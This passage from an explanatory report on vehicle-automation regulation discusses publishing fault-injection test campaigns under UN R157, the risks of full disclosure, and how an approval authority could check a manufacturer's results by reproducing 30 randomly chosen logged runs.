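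The argument for independent campaigns is that in an audit, the company seeking approval makes most of the important choices, including the fault models, the scenarios and the acceptance criteria, and the analysis remains confidential. Published results let others find mistakes in such choices. For example, readers can see the weakness in DriveFI's comparison of random and selected faults only because its researchers described both sets.

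Publication matters more because countries recognise each other's approvals, so a mistake by one authority can affect drivers in many countries. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal from July 2026 that would give other authorities 30 days to comment on how the regulation applies before an authority grants an approval. The proposal would not add a second set of fault tests.

Publishing everything also has drawbacks, because a list of the most damaging weight faults would help attackers, and a fixed public set of faults would encourage manufacturers to prepare only for those faults, as happened with image corruptions. A manufacturer could avoid most of these problems by publishing its fault models, pass/fail rules, number of runs and failures for each type of fault, while keeping the exact weights and signals confidential. When a driverless operator such as Waymo or Aurora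 describes its fault injection method, outsiders can see which faults it considered, but they also need the run counts and failures to judge how well the vehicle handled them.

The authority could also make better use of the manufacturer's campaign, instead of running its own, by repeating 30 runs drawn at random from the complete test log, on the track where possible and otherwise in the manufacturer's simulator. If all 30 matched the logged results, the share of runs that can't be reproduced would be at most about 10%, by the 3/*n* rule. R157 already permits this, because the one faulty unit it requires is only a minimum.
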